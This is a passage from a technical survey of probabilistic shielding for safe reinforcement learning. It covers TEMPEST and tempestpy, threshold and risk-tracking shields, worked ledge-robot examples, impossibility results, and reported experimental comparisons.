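0 [s=0]:  0.90006:(0 {wait}); 0.9:(1 {approach})
1 [s=1]:  0.9:(1 {cross})
2 [s=2]:  1:(0 {stay})
3 [s=3]:  (no action passes)
```

Each row starts with the state's number and the values of its variables. The allowed actions follow, each with its safety value in front. The crashed state has no allowed action, because "stay" has a safety value of 0 there. The 2021 paper specifies no fallback for such states.

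For a post-shield, the table lists every available action together with the action that the shield passes on. The first two rows would be:

```
0 [s=0]:  0{wait}:0{wait}; 1{approach}:1{approach}
1 [s=1]:  0{back}:1{cross}; 1{cross}:1{cross}
```

A robot that chooses to back off at the ledge will therefore cross instead.

### The warehouse experiment

Pranger and colleagues tested TEMPEST on a warehouse where a robot moves between shelves and has to avoid other robots. The floor plans had n × 3 shelves, with n between 2 and 20, and the models had between 5,184 and 186,624 states. Ten times as many shelves gave 36 times as many states, presumably because each state combines the positions of several robots.

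The shields used a horizon of 14 steps and a lenient relative threshold of λ = 0.9. When the robot has a completely safe action, such as standing still in an empty corner, the shield also allows actions with a risk of up to 10 per cent. In the ledge example, the shield would block nothing, since "back" has a safety value of 0.855, which is above the limit of 0.81.

The paper plots the time needed to compute each shield as the warehouse grows. The numerical part should be fast at these sizes. If each state has five actions with three outcomes each, 14 passes over the largest model take about 39 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second. The experiment measures only computing time, not how often a shielded robot collides or how well it does its job.

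PRISM-games also produced safe controllers for the warehouse that were comparable to the shield, but it took longer than TEMPEST. It returned an error when used to compute a controller that delivers packages as efficiently as possible in the long run.

The paper does not explain the error, but the likely cause is a known restriction in PRISM-games that TEMPEST does not have. For long-run averages, PRISM-games requires that one player can force the game, from any state and with probability 1, into any group of states where it could stay forever. The ledge example fails this condition because a docked robot can never reach X and a crashed robot can never reach D.

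### Shields for long-run costs

TEMPEST can also compute "optimal shields", which minimise the average cost per step over an unlimited run. They are always post-shields. In the warehouse, such a shield assigns a cost to waiting in front of a blocked corridor and sends the robot on a detour once that cost gets too high.

Another example is a shield that can override a traffic-light controller. It adds up two penalties, one for the cars waiting on each road and one for every override. The shield would take over the junction if overrides carried no penalty, and would never intervene if the penalty were very high. TEMPEST computed these shields orders of magnitude faster than an earlier program by Avni and colleagues.

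An optimal shield guarantees safety only if the costs account for it, because a policy that causes one serious accident a year can still have a low average cost.

### Building a shield from Python

TEMPEST was a command-line program, but most reinforcement learning researchers write their experiments in Python. Users had to write their own code to read TEMPEST's output table and connect it to the agent. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer published tempestpy, a Python library that does this for them. It extends stormpy, Storm's Python interface. Volk and colleagues credit stormpy with making Storm easy to integrate into other workflows.

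Applied to the ledge example, the library's sample code looks like this:

```
factory = ShieldFactory(
    model="ledge.prism",
    property="Pmin=? [ F<=15 \"unsafe\" ]",
)
shield = factory.build(ShieldConfig(threshold=0.05))
```

Here `ledge.prism` would contain the same module as before, but with `mdp` at the top and no player block. The shield factory runs the query once, before training starts, and stores the risk of every action in every state. The second command compares these risks with a threshold.

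The threshold in tempestpy is an upper limit on risk, while the older γ is a lower limit on the safety value. A threshold of 0.05 corresponds to γ = 0.95, and a threshold of 0.11 to γ = 0.89. Copying γ = 0.89 from an old property into the new threshold field produces a shield that allows a risk of up to 89 per cent. The table shows the effect of each setting at the ledge with a horizon of 15 steps.

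| Action | Risk | threshold=0.05 | threshold=0.11 | threshold=0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.09997 | allowed as fallback | allowed | allowed |
| approach | 0.1 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| back | 0.14495 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| cross | 0.1 | allowed as fallback | allowed | allowed |

With a threshold of 0.05, no action in A or L passes. The library then allows only the action with the lowest risk, so the robot has to wait in A until it drifts to the ledge and then cross. "Approach" would get it to the ledge sooner and is riskier by only 0.00003.

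For unbounded queries, TEMPEST already had certified stopping rules for MDPs, and Pranger and Könighofer added them for stochastic games.

### Connecting the shield to the agent

The shield stores risks for states of the model, but the agent receives observations, such as sensor readings or camera images. The user therefore has to write a function that converts an observation into values of the model's variables. For the ledge example, it could look like this:

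```
def model_state(obs):
    if obs["crashed"]:
        return {"s": 3}
    if obs["docked"]:
        return {"s": 2}
    if obs["metres_to_ledge"] < 0.5:
        return {"s": 1}
    return {"s": 0}
```

The function leaves out everything that does not affect safety, such as the battery level or the next delivery. It also must round continuous readings to one of the model's states, which can introduce errors that the model checker cannot detect. For example, if the robot can already slip at a distance of 0.6 metres, the shield will look up the values for A when it should use those for L. Similarly, Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

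The library connects to the agent through Gymnasium, a standard Python interface between learning algorithms and their environments. A wrapper is code placed between the two so that neither has to change much.

`PreShieldWrapper` converts each observation into a model state, looks up the allowed actions, and gives the learning algorithm a list with "true" or "false" for each action. `PostShieldWrapper` intercepts the action the agent has chosen. The user can set the replacement to be a fixed action, the safest action, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. The last option interferes least with what the agent has learned.

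### Experiments in MiniGridSafe

The user still needs a model, and writing one requires knowledge of the PRISM language that many researchers in reinforcement learning lack. For one family of test environments, Pranger and Könighofer automated this step. MiniGrid is a popular library of small grid worlds in which an agent moves from cell to cell. Their extension, MiniGridSafe, adds several sources of danger:

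- On slippery tiles, the agent may end up in a neighbouring cell.
- With "sticky actions", the agent sometimes repeats a move several times, as a robot with unreliable controls might.
- Other characters follow lists of tasks, such as going to a cell, moving at random or following the agent.

A single command, `write_prism()`, translates such an environment into a PRISM model. The model is a stochastic game if the environment contains opponents and an MDP otherwise. The user needs no function to convert observations, because the model has the same structure as the environment.

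The library's paper reports tests of the workflow on two environments, with five training runs for each setting. Agents without a shield trained with ordinary proximal policy optimization, and agents with a shield trained with the masked version.

In the first environment, the agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava, where it slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile is tilted. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. The shields used the unbounded query `Pmin=? [ F "AgentLava" ]` with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either threshold, the agent kept its distance from the lava, reached a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. The agent without a shield also learned to collect a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

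In the second environment, an opponent patrols a fixed route and the agent has to reach the goal without being caught. The rewards were again 1 and −1, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. The shield used `<<agent>> Pmin=? [ F "AgentCaught" ]` with a threshold of 0. In the shield's model, the opponent tries to catch the agent instead of following a fixed route, so the shield allows only moves after which the opponent cannot force a capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and kept earning low rewards.

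Könighofer and colleagues had used TEMPEST for a similar test, in which a drone had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone, which the shield's model treated as hostile. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned in a fraction of the time. Unlike in the other test, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the second drone too, and earned about as much reward. The shield seems to speed up learning in both tests, while the final performance without one depends on how hard avoidance is to learn.

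These demonstrations use small environments that the model matches exactly, because the same software produced both. They show that the tools work together and that a shield can help learning when its model is correct. They don't compare shields with other methods for safe reinforcement learning.

The result also depends on the settings. In TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025), students use the same tools on a grid with lava. They have to find a horizon below 30 steps and a threshold with which the shield keeps the agent out of the lava, and also settings with which it prevents the agent from ever reaching the goal. The software draws a map of the shield, where cells are yellow if the shield blocks some actions, orange if it allows only fallback actions, and red if the agent has already violated the property.

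TEMPEST's main technical limit is model size, because it lists every state individually and can handle only models whose states fit into memory. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states at once.

### One policy or a set of actions

Other tools compute the same probabilities, but most of them return a single policy.

| Tool | Models | Output |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | MDPs | one optimal policy |
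| PRISM-games | stochastic games | one optimal policy |
| Storm | MDPs | one optimal policy |
| TEMPEST | MDPs and stochastic games | all allowed actions with their values, or a replacement for each blocked action |
| UPPAAL Tiga | games with clocks | all allowed actions |
| UPPAAL Stratego | random systems with clocks and continuous variables | one learned policy |
| UPPAAL COSHY | random systems with clocks and continuous variables | all allowed actions |

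PRISM exports an optimal policy if the user adds the switch `-exportstrat` to a query. With Storm, stormpy returns one if the user sets `extract_scheduler=True`. For the ledge example and 14 steps, such a policy chooses "wait" in A at first, because its value of 0.90006 is slightly higher than the 0.9 for "approach". The policy does not show that "approach" is almost as safe. A robot that is learning to make deliveries needs this information, unlike one that only follows the policy.

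For a bounded requirement, the single policy has the advantage that its choice can change during the run. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that PRISM-games then produces a policy with memory, which can cross at the ledge early in the run and back off near the end. TEMPEST's table always gives the answer for a full 14 steps, even when fewer remain.

With a little programming, any of these checkers can also provide the values for a shield. For example, PRISM can compute the best value of every state for 13 steps, and one more pass, as in step 3 above, gives the safety value of every action for 14 steps. TEMPEST does this for users and also applies the threshold.

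The UPPAAL tools come from a different tradition, the analysis of systems with clocks. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, present a program that computes shields for systems with continuous variables. One of their examples is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing by hitting it at the right moments. The program works as follows:

1. It divides the possible positions and speeds of the ball into a grid of small cells.
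2. In each cell, it picks several evenly spaced points and simulates each action from there until the player's next decision.
3. It records which cells the simulations reach.
4. It computes the classical shield on this grid from the recorded outcomes.

For the bouncing ball, the grid had 1.43 million cells and the computation took 218 seconds. Another algorithm merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 regions, making the shield small enough for simple hardware. A policy trained under the shield had no unsafe runs in 10,000 simulations.

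COSHY has no risk threshold because it records only whether an outcome occurred in a simulation, not how likely it is. In the ledge example, it would block crossing if even one simulated robot slipped. But there is a 12 per cent chance that no robot would slip in 20 simulations, and COSHY would then treat crossing as safe. More simulations make this mistake less likely but cannot rule it out, so Brorholt and colleagues test their shields statistically afterwards.

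TEMPEST does not seem to be the only available tool for computing shields in probabilistic environments, although Pranger and Könighofer write that they know of no other. COSHY accepts models with random behaviour, though it ignores the probabilities. A Python module described on the documentation page *Probabilistic Shielding* works with Gymnasium and implements a 2025 method by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall. The module limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state during a run, whereas TEMPEST tests each decision separately.

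## Does choosing only safe actions keep the whole run safe?

A shield that checks every action against a threshold of 0.92 doesn't guarantee that the agent will crash in at most 8 per cent of its runs. An action's safety value covers only the next h steps, and it assumes that the agent then takes the safest actions, which nothing obliges it to do. A user might still expect such a guarantee, since Könighofer and colleagues describe shielding as a method that "ensures provable safety".

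The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that a relative threshold requires each action in a run to pass the test in the state where the agent takes it. This condition doesn't depend on whether the run ever becomes unsafe. With h = 3 and λ = 0.95, a run in which the robot approaches the ledge, backs off and slips meets the condition at every step.

### A robot that may only back off

With h = 3 and γ = 0.92, the shield allows both actions in A but only "back" in L. The robot can therefore visit the ledge any number of times but can never reach the docking station. Each visit carries a 5 per cent chance of a crash, so the probability of a crash within n visits is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

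| Visits to the ledge | Probability of a crash so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.143 |
| 14 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 0.994 |

Retreating three times is already riskier than crossing on the first visit, which has a risk of 0.1. A robot that always approaches makes 14 visits in 28 steps. One that always waits in A takes about 42 steps on average to make as many, so waiting only delays the crash.

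Each of the shield's checks is correct, because whenever the robot is at the ledge, some policy would keep it safe for the next three steps with probability 0.926. But each check covers only the next three steps, and the shield never adds up the risks the robot has already taken. In this case the shield also makes matters worse, because every policy it allows crashes with probability 1, while a robot without a shield could cross.

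Passing every check gives a weak bound on the crash probability of the whole run. An action whose risk is at most 0.08 causes a crash on its own step with probability at most 0.08, so if some action always passes, the robot stays safe for n steps with probability at least 0.92ⁿ. For 28 steps, that is only 0.097. To use this bound to keep the total crash probability below 0.05 over 1,000 steps, we would need to limit each action's risk to about 0.00005, and no action in A or L has a risk nearly that low.

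### A longer horizon does not close the gap

Suppose we use an unbounded horizon instead. Backing off has a risk of 0.145 and crossing has a risk of 0.1, so both actions pass with γ = 0.85. But a robot that always backs off crashes with probability 1. The check allows this because 0.145 is the risk of backing off once and then crossing on the next visit, and the check uses that figure at every visit, even if the robot never crosses.

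The same thing can happen in a model without loops. Heck and colleagues use an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between a harmless action and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. The last stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does.

| First stage | Second stage | Probability of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0.1 |
| risky | harmless | 0.19 |
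| harmless | risky | 0.19 |
| risky | risky | 0.271 |

If the risk limit for the whole run is 0.2, the agent can take one risky action but not two. A shield with γ = 0.8 allows both, because each has a safety value of 0.81 when the safest actions follow. Whether the risky action is acceptable in the second stage depends on what the agent did in the first, and a table with one entry per state doesn't record that.

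The excess of an action is its risk minus the lowest risk in the same state. For an unbounded horizon, the crash probability of a policy is the lowest risk in the initial state plus the expected sum of the excesses along the run. A threshold limits the size of each excess but not how many are added. In the example, each risky action has an excess of 0.09, and a run that starts with a risky action reaches the second stage with probability 0.9, so the crash probability of choosing the risky action both times is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.271. At the ledge, each retreat has an excess of 0.045, and a robot that always backs off makes 20 visits on average before it crashes, so its crash probability is 0.1 + 20 × 0.045 = 1.

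### Strong and weak guarantees

To compare shields, Heck and colleagues set a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the start of a run. They call a policy safe if it stays within this limit, and they assume that at least one safe policy exists. A good shield should make unsafe policies safe and leave safe policies alone. Each of these aims has a strong and a weak version:

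| Guarantee | What it means |
|---|---|
| strong safety | Whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy stays within the limit. |
| weak safety | At every point, the shielded choices so far could belong to a safe policy. |
| strong permissiveness | The shield never changes a choice of a safe policy. |
| weak permissiveness | The shield changes a choice only if the agent's choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy. |

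The δ-shield, which limits the ratio between an action's risk and the lowest risk, has neither of the weak guarantees in general. If the limit is 0.1 and the only decision is between an action with no risk and one with a risk of 0.1, no policy can exceed the limit. The δ-shield still blocks the second action for every δ above 0, so it isn't weakly permissive. If the two risks are instead 0.1 and 0.11, the shield with δ = 0.8 allows both actions, since 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088 is below the lowest risk, 0.1. An agent that takes the riskier action has exceeded the limit, and no later action can undo this.

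### Why no shield can have both strong guarantees

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield is both strongly safe and strongly permissive. A robot at a fork illustrates the proof for a limit of 0.5. Chance sends the robot left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side it can stop, which is safe, or jump, which always ends in a crash. The five states are the fork, the left side, the right side, "stopped" and "crashed".

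1. Suppose that a shield has both strong guarantees.
2. A robot that would jump on either side crashes with probability 1. By strong safety, the shield has to change its choice on at least one side, say the left.
3. Another robot would jump on the left but stop on the right. When it arrives on the left, it has the same history as the first robot and proposes the same action, so the shield changes its choice too.
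4. But the second robot crashes with probability 0.5, which is within the limit. By strong permissiveness, the shield may not change its choice, so no such shield exists.

If the shield intervenes on the right instead, the same argument applies to a robot that jumps only there.

For another limit ν, let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The fork leads to each side with probability x, straight to a crash with probability ν − x, and otherwise to "stopped". A robot that jumps on only one side crashes with probability ν, and one that jumps on both sides crashes with probability ν + x. For example, if ν = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.15. The four steps work as before.

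A crash probability is a sum over all the ways a run could go, but the shield observes only the current run. When the robot is on the left, the shield can't determine what the robot would have done on the right. The theorem therefore depends on what information the shield has. If training is over and the policy is fixed, we can query it on both sides and calculate its crash probability directly. This doesn't help during learning, because the policy for the other side may not be settled yet.

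With a limit of zero, the conflict disappears and the classical shield has both strong guarantees. A jump on the left breaks this limit whatever the robot would do on the right. In general, a policy meets a limit of zero only if every branch of the run is free of risk, so the shield can check each branch separately. With a positive limit, the branches share a risk allowance, so the amount available to one branch depends on how much the others require.

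### Keeping a running account of risk

A shield that can't see the other branches has to make an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the safest actions everywhere except on the path it has actually followed. It keeps a running total of the excess risk on that path, which they call the incurred risk:

```
incurred risk = sum over the choices so far of
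                P(history before the choice) × (risk of the choice − lowest risk in that state)
```

The probability of the history includes both the agent's random choices and the chance events. The shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk is at most the limit minus the lowest risk at the start. Once the incurred risk exceeds that amount, the shield allows only the safest actions.

In the original ledge example with an unbounded horizon and a limit of 0.2, the lowest risk in A is 0.1, so the robot may add up to another 0.1. If it keeps approaching and backing off, its first retreat adds 0.045 and its second adds 0.95 × 0.045, for a total of 0.088. A third retreat would bring the total to 0.128, so the shield makes the robot cross. The crash probability of the whole run is 0.1 + 0.088 = 0.188, which is within the limit.

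If the robot waits in A instead of approaching, the shield never intervenes and the robot crashes with probability 1. Each wait has two possible outcomes, so it at least halves the probability of any particular history. Along any single path, the incurred risk never exceeds 0.043, however often the robot backs off. Crashing with probability 1 is still consistent with weak safety, because the choices on each path could belong to a policy that behaves safely on all the others.

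The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent takes the most dangerous actions everywhere else. It adds up how much each choice reduces the worst possible outcome:

```
incurred safety = sum over the choices so far of
                  P(history before the choice) × (highest risk in that state − highest risk after the choice)
```

Here "highest risk" means the crash probability if the agent takes the most dangerous actions from then on. The shield allows only the safest actions until the incurred safety is at least the highest risk at the start minus the limit. The agent may then choose freely, because the run would stay within the limit even with the worst behaviour on every other branch.

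The highest risk at the ledge is 1, because a robot can keep backing off until it crashes. The robot would have to accumulate 0.8 of incurred safety, and backing off adds nothing to the total, so the pessimistic shield makes it cross on every first visit.

| Behaviour of the robot | Threshold shield, h = 3, γ = 0.92 | Optimistic shield, limit 0.2 | Pessimistic shield, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
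| approaches in A, backs off in L | 1 | 0.188 | 0.1 |
| waits in A, backs off in L | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The entries are the probabilities that the robot ever crashes. The optimistic shield has weak safety and strong permissiveness, and the pessimistic shield has strong safety and weak permissiveness. Both shields also handle agents that choose at random. In the three-stage example with a limit of 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two actions in the first stage. The optimistic shield lets the agent proceed because the incurred risk is 0.045, below the allowance of 0.1. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.071, but the value is only 0.0405, so it replaces the coin toss with the harmless action.

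### Deciding in advance which risks to allow

At the fork, the optimistic shield allows a jump on either side, which can exceed the limit of 0.5, and the pessimistic shield allows no jumps. A shield that allows jumps only on the left stays within the limit, but it can't allow any further policy without exceeding it. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. The fork has many saturated shields. One allows jumps only on the right, and another allows the robot to jump with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right.

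Saturated shields always exist, but there is no known algorithm that computes one for every MDP. Heck and colleagues therefore approximate them from a log of the agent's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of a history and the choice the agent made after it.
3. Add this choice to the shield, together with the choices that lead up to it.
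4. Calculate the crash probability of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
5. Keep the addition if this probability is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the log ends.

If the log for the fork begins with a jump on the left, the shield accepts that jump. It rejects a later jump on the right, because if it accepted both, the most dangerous allowed policy would crash with probability 1. The result depends on the order of the log, and a useless risk near the beginning can use up the allowance for a useful one.

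This procedure also works without an existing log. In the online version, the shield starts with the safest actions, records what the agent proposes during each episode and updates itself afterwards. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and can allow it from the next episode on.

The shield has to wait until the end of the episode to update. Suppose the shield for the fork updated at every step. Whichever way the robot went, it would propose a jump, and the shield would accept it as the first addition because the robot had not proposed a jump on the other side in that run. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but the robot would crash with probability 1.

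A shield based on whole histories learns slowly, because it treats two visits to the same state as different cases if the robot got there by different routes. Heck and colleagues also build a memoryless version, which accepts or rejects a choice based only on the current state. This version needs less data and storage but can't express rules such as "one risky action but not two".

### Giving the agent a risk allowance

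Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining allowance part of the state. The agent sees a pair (s, q), where q is the highest crash probability it may still accept. At the start, q is the limit for the whole run. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and also decides what allowance it will have in each possible next state. Two rules restrict its decision:

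- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed q.
- The allowance in each next state must be at least the lowest risk achievable from there.

A crashed state always needs an allowance of 1, so any chance of a crash has to come out of q. With a limit of 0.2, a robot that starts in A and wants to back off has these allowances:

| State | Allowance q | Action |
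|---|---|---|
| L, first visit | 0.2 | back: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.2 |
| L, second visit | 0.158 | back: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.114 = 0.158 |
| L, third visit | 0.114 | back would leave only 0.067 for A, but A needs at least 0.1 |

On the third visit, the robot can back off with probability at most 0.30 and must otherwise cross. Waiting in A doesn't let it avoid the limit. If it waits with an allowance of 0.2, it can have an allowance of 0.3 after drifting to the ledge only if it accepts 0.1 after staying in A.

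Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in this enlarged model stays within the limit, including every policy the agent tries during training, and that the best safe policy of the original model is still available. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because their agent provides information that an ordinary agent doesn't. At the fork, the robot has to choose an allowance of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, or the reverse, before the side is determined by chance. Either safe policy is possible.

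If the lowest risks computed for the second rule are below their true values, an agent can reach a state with a risk allowance that no policy can meet. The method therefore uses upper bounds on these risks from interval iteration.

The added choice makes learning harder, since the agent must also learn to divide its allowance sensibly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield with proximal policy optimization (PPO) in a media-streaming task, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, and the safety model for Pac-Man had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limits throughout. In most environments it learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly in two where the shortest route led through lava. Agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two common methods that build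 the constraint into the learning algorithm, also learned to stay within the limits, but neither method earned good rewards in every environment. The tests included no other shields, so they don't show whether a simple threshold would have done as well.

A simpler remedy is to divide the allowance among the steps beforehand. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own risk limit, and the limits add up to no more than the total allowance. For a run of T steps, each limit can be the total divided by T. If the risk of the agent's action exceeds the current step's limit, a backup policy trained for safety takes over.

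With a total of 0.2 and ten steps, each limit is 0.02. At the ledge every action has an unbounded risk of at least 0.1, so the backup policy would make all the decisions in A and L. The limits must also leave room for risks that the backup policy can't avoid. Suppose a run begins with an unavoidable crash probability of 0.19, and the agent then takes nine actions with a risk of just under 0.02 each, even though harmless ones are available. Every action passes its own test, but the total crash probability is about 0.32.

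*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea of an allowance to a robust model, and *ProSh* (2025) extends it to agents that learn without a known model. The allowance in *ProSh* is an expected discounted cost, so a late crash uses up less of it than an early one, and it doesn't directly limit the probability of a crash.

### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four models: the slippery corridor (15 states), a power-management problem (797 states), and two drone-delivery tasks (1,859 and about 87,000 states). They used three agents in each model. The greedy agent had learned to maximise reward without regard for safety, the timid agent had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and the random agent chose among the available actions with equal probability. They tested each agent with three limits in each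 model, for a total of 36 combinations.

The table shows five of them. Each entry gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Model, agent and limit | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% | 0, 2% |
| power, greedy, 0.05 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% | 0.044, 84% |
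| small drone, greedy, 0.2 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
| small drone, random, 0.2 | 0, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0, 72% | 0, 72% | 0.027, 81% |
| large drone, greedy, 0.2 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% | 0, 16% |

The additive shield, which allows a fixed margin above the lowest risk, exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, seven of them in the power-management model. With the random agent on the small drone task, the crash probability was 0.052 for all three limits. That is well below the limit of 0.2, slightly above 0.05 and far above 0.01.

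The shields built from logs stayed within the limit, as the theory requires, and usually allowed more than the other safe shields. In a few combinations, the additive shield also stayed within the limit and allowed clearly more (see the last two rows of the table). The logs hardly helped with the random agent on the small drone task, presumably because it rarely repeats a history. The memoryless shield did better there because it can reuse information about a state on every visit.

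The optimistic and pessimistic shields did poorly. The optimistic shield let 59 per cent of runs become unsafe with the greedy agent on the large drone task and a limit of 0.2. The pessimistic shield allowed about as few choices as the classical one in all 36 combinations, so its strong safety is of little practical use in these models.

The shields add a moderate amount of computation. Including simulation time, the additive shield made between 2,200 and 3,000 decisions per second, the offline shield between 1,600 and 2,300, and the online shield between 700 and 1,800. The shields built from logs are slower because they solve a small linear program to check each choice. The online shield also slows down as episodes get longer. On the small drone task, it made only about 300 decisions per second when episodes had 200 steps instead of 50, which is still less than 4 milliseconds per decision.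 The additive shield needed about 14 megabytes of extra memory, and the other two needed at most 500.

The offline shields used a million steps of recorded behaviour, although with a limit of 0.2 most were almost as permissive after 40,000. Collecting this many steps is easy in a simulator but can take weeks with a physical robot.

### When a simple threshold is good enough

A threshold shield needs no record of the past, and it allows the same actions in a state however the agent got there. Jansen and colleagues found that agents with such a shield had fewer safety violations and performed better than unshielded agents, both in Pac-Man and with warehouse robots.

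Some tasks also have no meaningful limit for the whole run. In the ledge example without a refuge, no policy can meet a limit below 1. Heck and colleagues' shields and the risk allowance of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues both require a policy that meets the limit. To use either, we would have to divide the robot's work into runs of fixed length, such as a 500-step shift, and set a limit for each. A threshold shield can work without this division, but it then controls only the risk of each decision.

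Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that the shields of Jansen and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and may violate safety in practice. Heck and colleagues' results support this objection and show that the outcome depends heavily on the agent. On the small drone task with a limit of 0.2, the additive shield kept the random agent well within the limit but did nothing to restrain the greedy one. A threshold tuned with one agent may therefore not suit another, or the same agent after more training.

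But a designer can check a particular threshold shield before using it. Because the shield allows the same actions on every visit to a state, we can delete the blocked actions from the model and then run the query `Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]`. This gives the highest crash probability over all policies that the shield allows. For the ledge with h = 3 and γ = 0.92, the query returns 1, so some allowed policy eventually crashes with probability 1. With h = 14 and γ = 0.89, the shield blocks only "back" and the query returns 0.1, so no agent that uses this shield can have a total crash probability above 0.1. For a run of fixed length, the designer can add the number of steps to the query. If the result is too high, the designer can try a stricter threshold or a longer horizon and repeat the check, or use one of the shields that track risk over the whole run.

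## How are the values computed when the model is too large?

The backward computation needs an entry for every state, so TEMPEST cannot check a model that doesn't fit into memory. Models reach that size quickly because each additional agent or feature multiplies the number of states.

### How the states multiply

Suppose two robots share the ledge and take turns to move. Each can be in four places, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Each state must also include whose turn it is, so the model has 16 × 2 = 32 states. With ten robots, it has 4¹⁰ × 10, or about 10.5 million. Adding features to a single robot also multiplies the number of states. A battery with ten charge levels increases the four states of the original example to 40. Adding six parcels, each either waiting or delivered, multiplies that by 2⁶ = 64, giving 2,560 states.

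For the classic Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues estimate that the full model has roughly 10⁵⁰ states. Most of these differ only in which dots remain, since n dots have 2ⁿ combinations. Their safety-relevant model has about 10¹² states because it records only where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whose turn it is. About 126 dots would account for the factor of 10³⁸ between the two models. The smaller model is still too large for the ordinary loop, because one list of its values would take up 8 terabytes.

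### What a safety-relevant model leaves out

A safety-relevant model keeps only the features that matter for the safety property. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination. Rewards can also be left out, since safety values don't depend on them.

A feature can be left out without changing any safety value if it does not affect which states are labelled unsafe, which actions are available, or the transition probabilities of the remaining features. For example, the parcels can be left out if a loaded robot slips as often as an empty one, but leaving out the battery can change the values if the robot slips more often when the charge is low. In Pac-Man, the dots matter only when the last one is eaten, because that ends the game and puts Pac-Man out of danger. A model without dots therefore overestimates the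 risk near the end of a game, which makes the shield too strict but not unsafe.

Other omissions do make a shield unsafe. In UPPAAL COSHY, the user chooses which variables to include in the grid, and the program gives every omitted variable its initial value in all simulations. If the robot starts with a full battery and the user omits the charge, COSHY computes a shield for a robot whose battery is always full. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound, and they recommend omitting a variable only if it has the same value at every decision or merely tracks performance, such as a running cost.

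### Checking the model in pieces

Jansen and colleagues use Storm to evaluate a separate ten-step model for each state in which Pac-Man has to decide, so they never build the model with 10¹² states. Each ten-step model has roughly a million states. The program can discard each one after use, so memory is no longer a problem. It can also check several at once, because the safety value of an action doesn't depend on what the shield blocks elsewhere.

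The largest maze required 269,426 checks and took about five and a half hours on a single processor core. That is 0.07 seconds per check, so most pieces were probably much smaller than a million states. Neighbouring pieces overlap, and the checker evaluates the shared states repeatedly, so one run of the ordinary loop is usually faster for a model that fits into memory.

Each piece can also leave out opponents too far away to matter. If Pac-Man and a ghost both move one cell per round, a ghost more than 2k cells away cannot catch him within k rounds, so removing it does not change any of the values for that horizon.

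### Shielding only the critical states

In many states the shield blocks no actions. With h = 3 and γ = 0.92, both actions pass in A, so a shield that covers only the ledge has the same effect as one that covers every state. In a large model, the designer has to guess which states need a shield before computing any values, and the agent has no protection in the others.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), another version of the same work, tests this in a simulated warehouse. A forklift truck has to collect packages from the shelves and deliver them to the exit without colliding with other trucks in the narrow corridors. It gains 20 points each time it loads or delivers a package and 500 for delivering them all. It loses 1 point per step and 500 for a collision. The area near the exit is the most dangerous because every truck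 has to go there. The shields covered only the crossings closest to the exit, and each agent trained for 300 episodes.

| Crossings shielded | Average score | Share of episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

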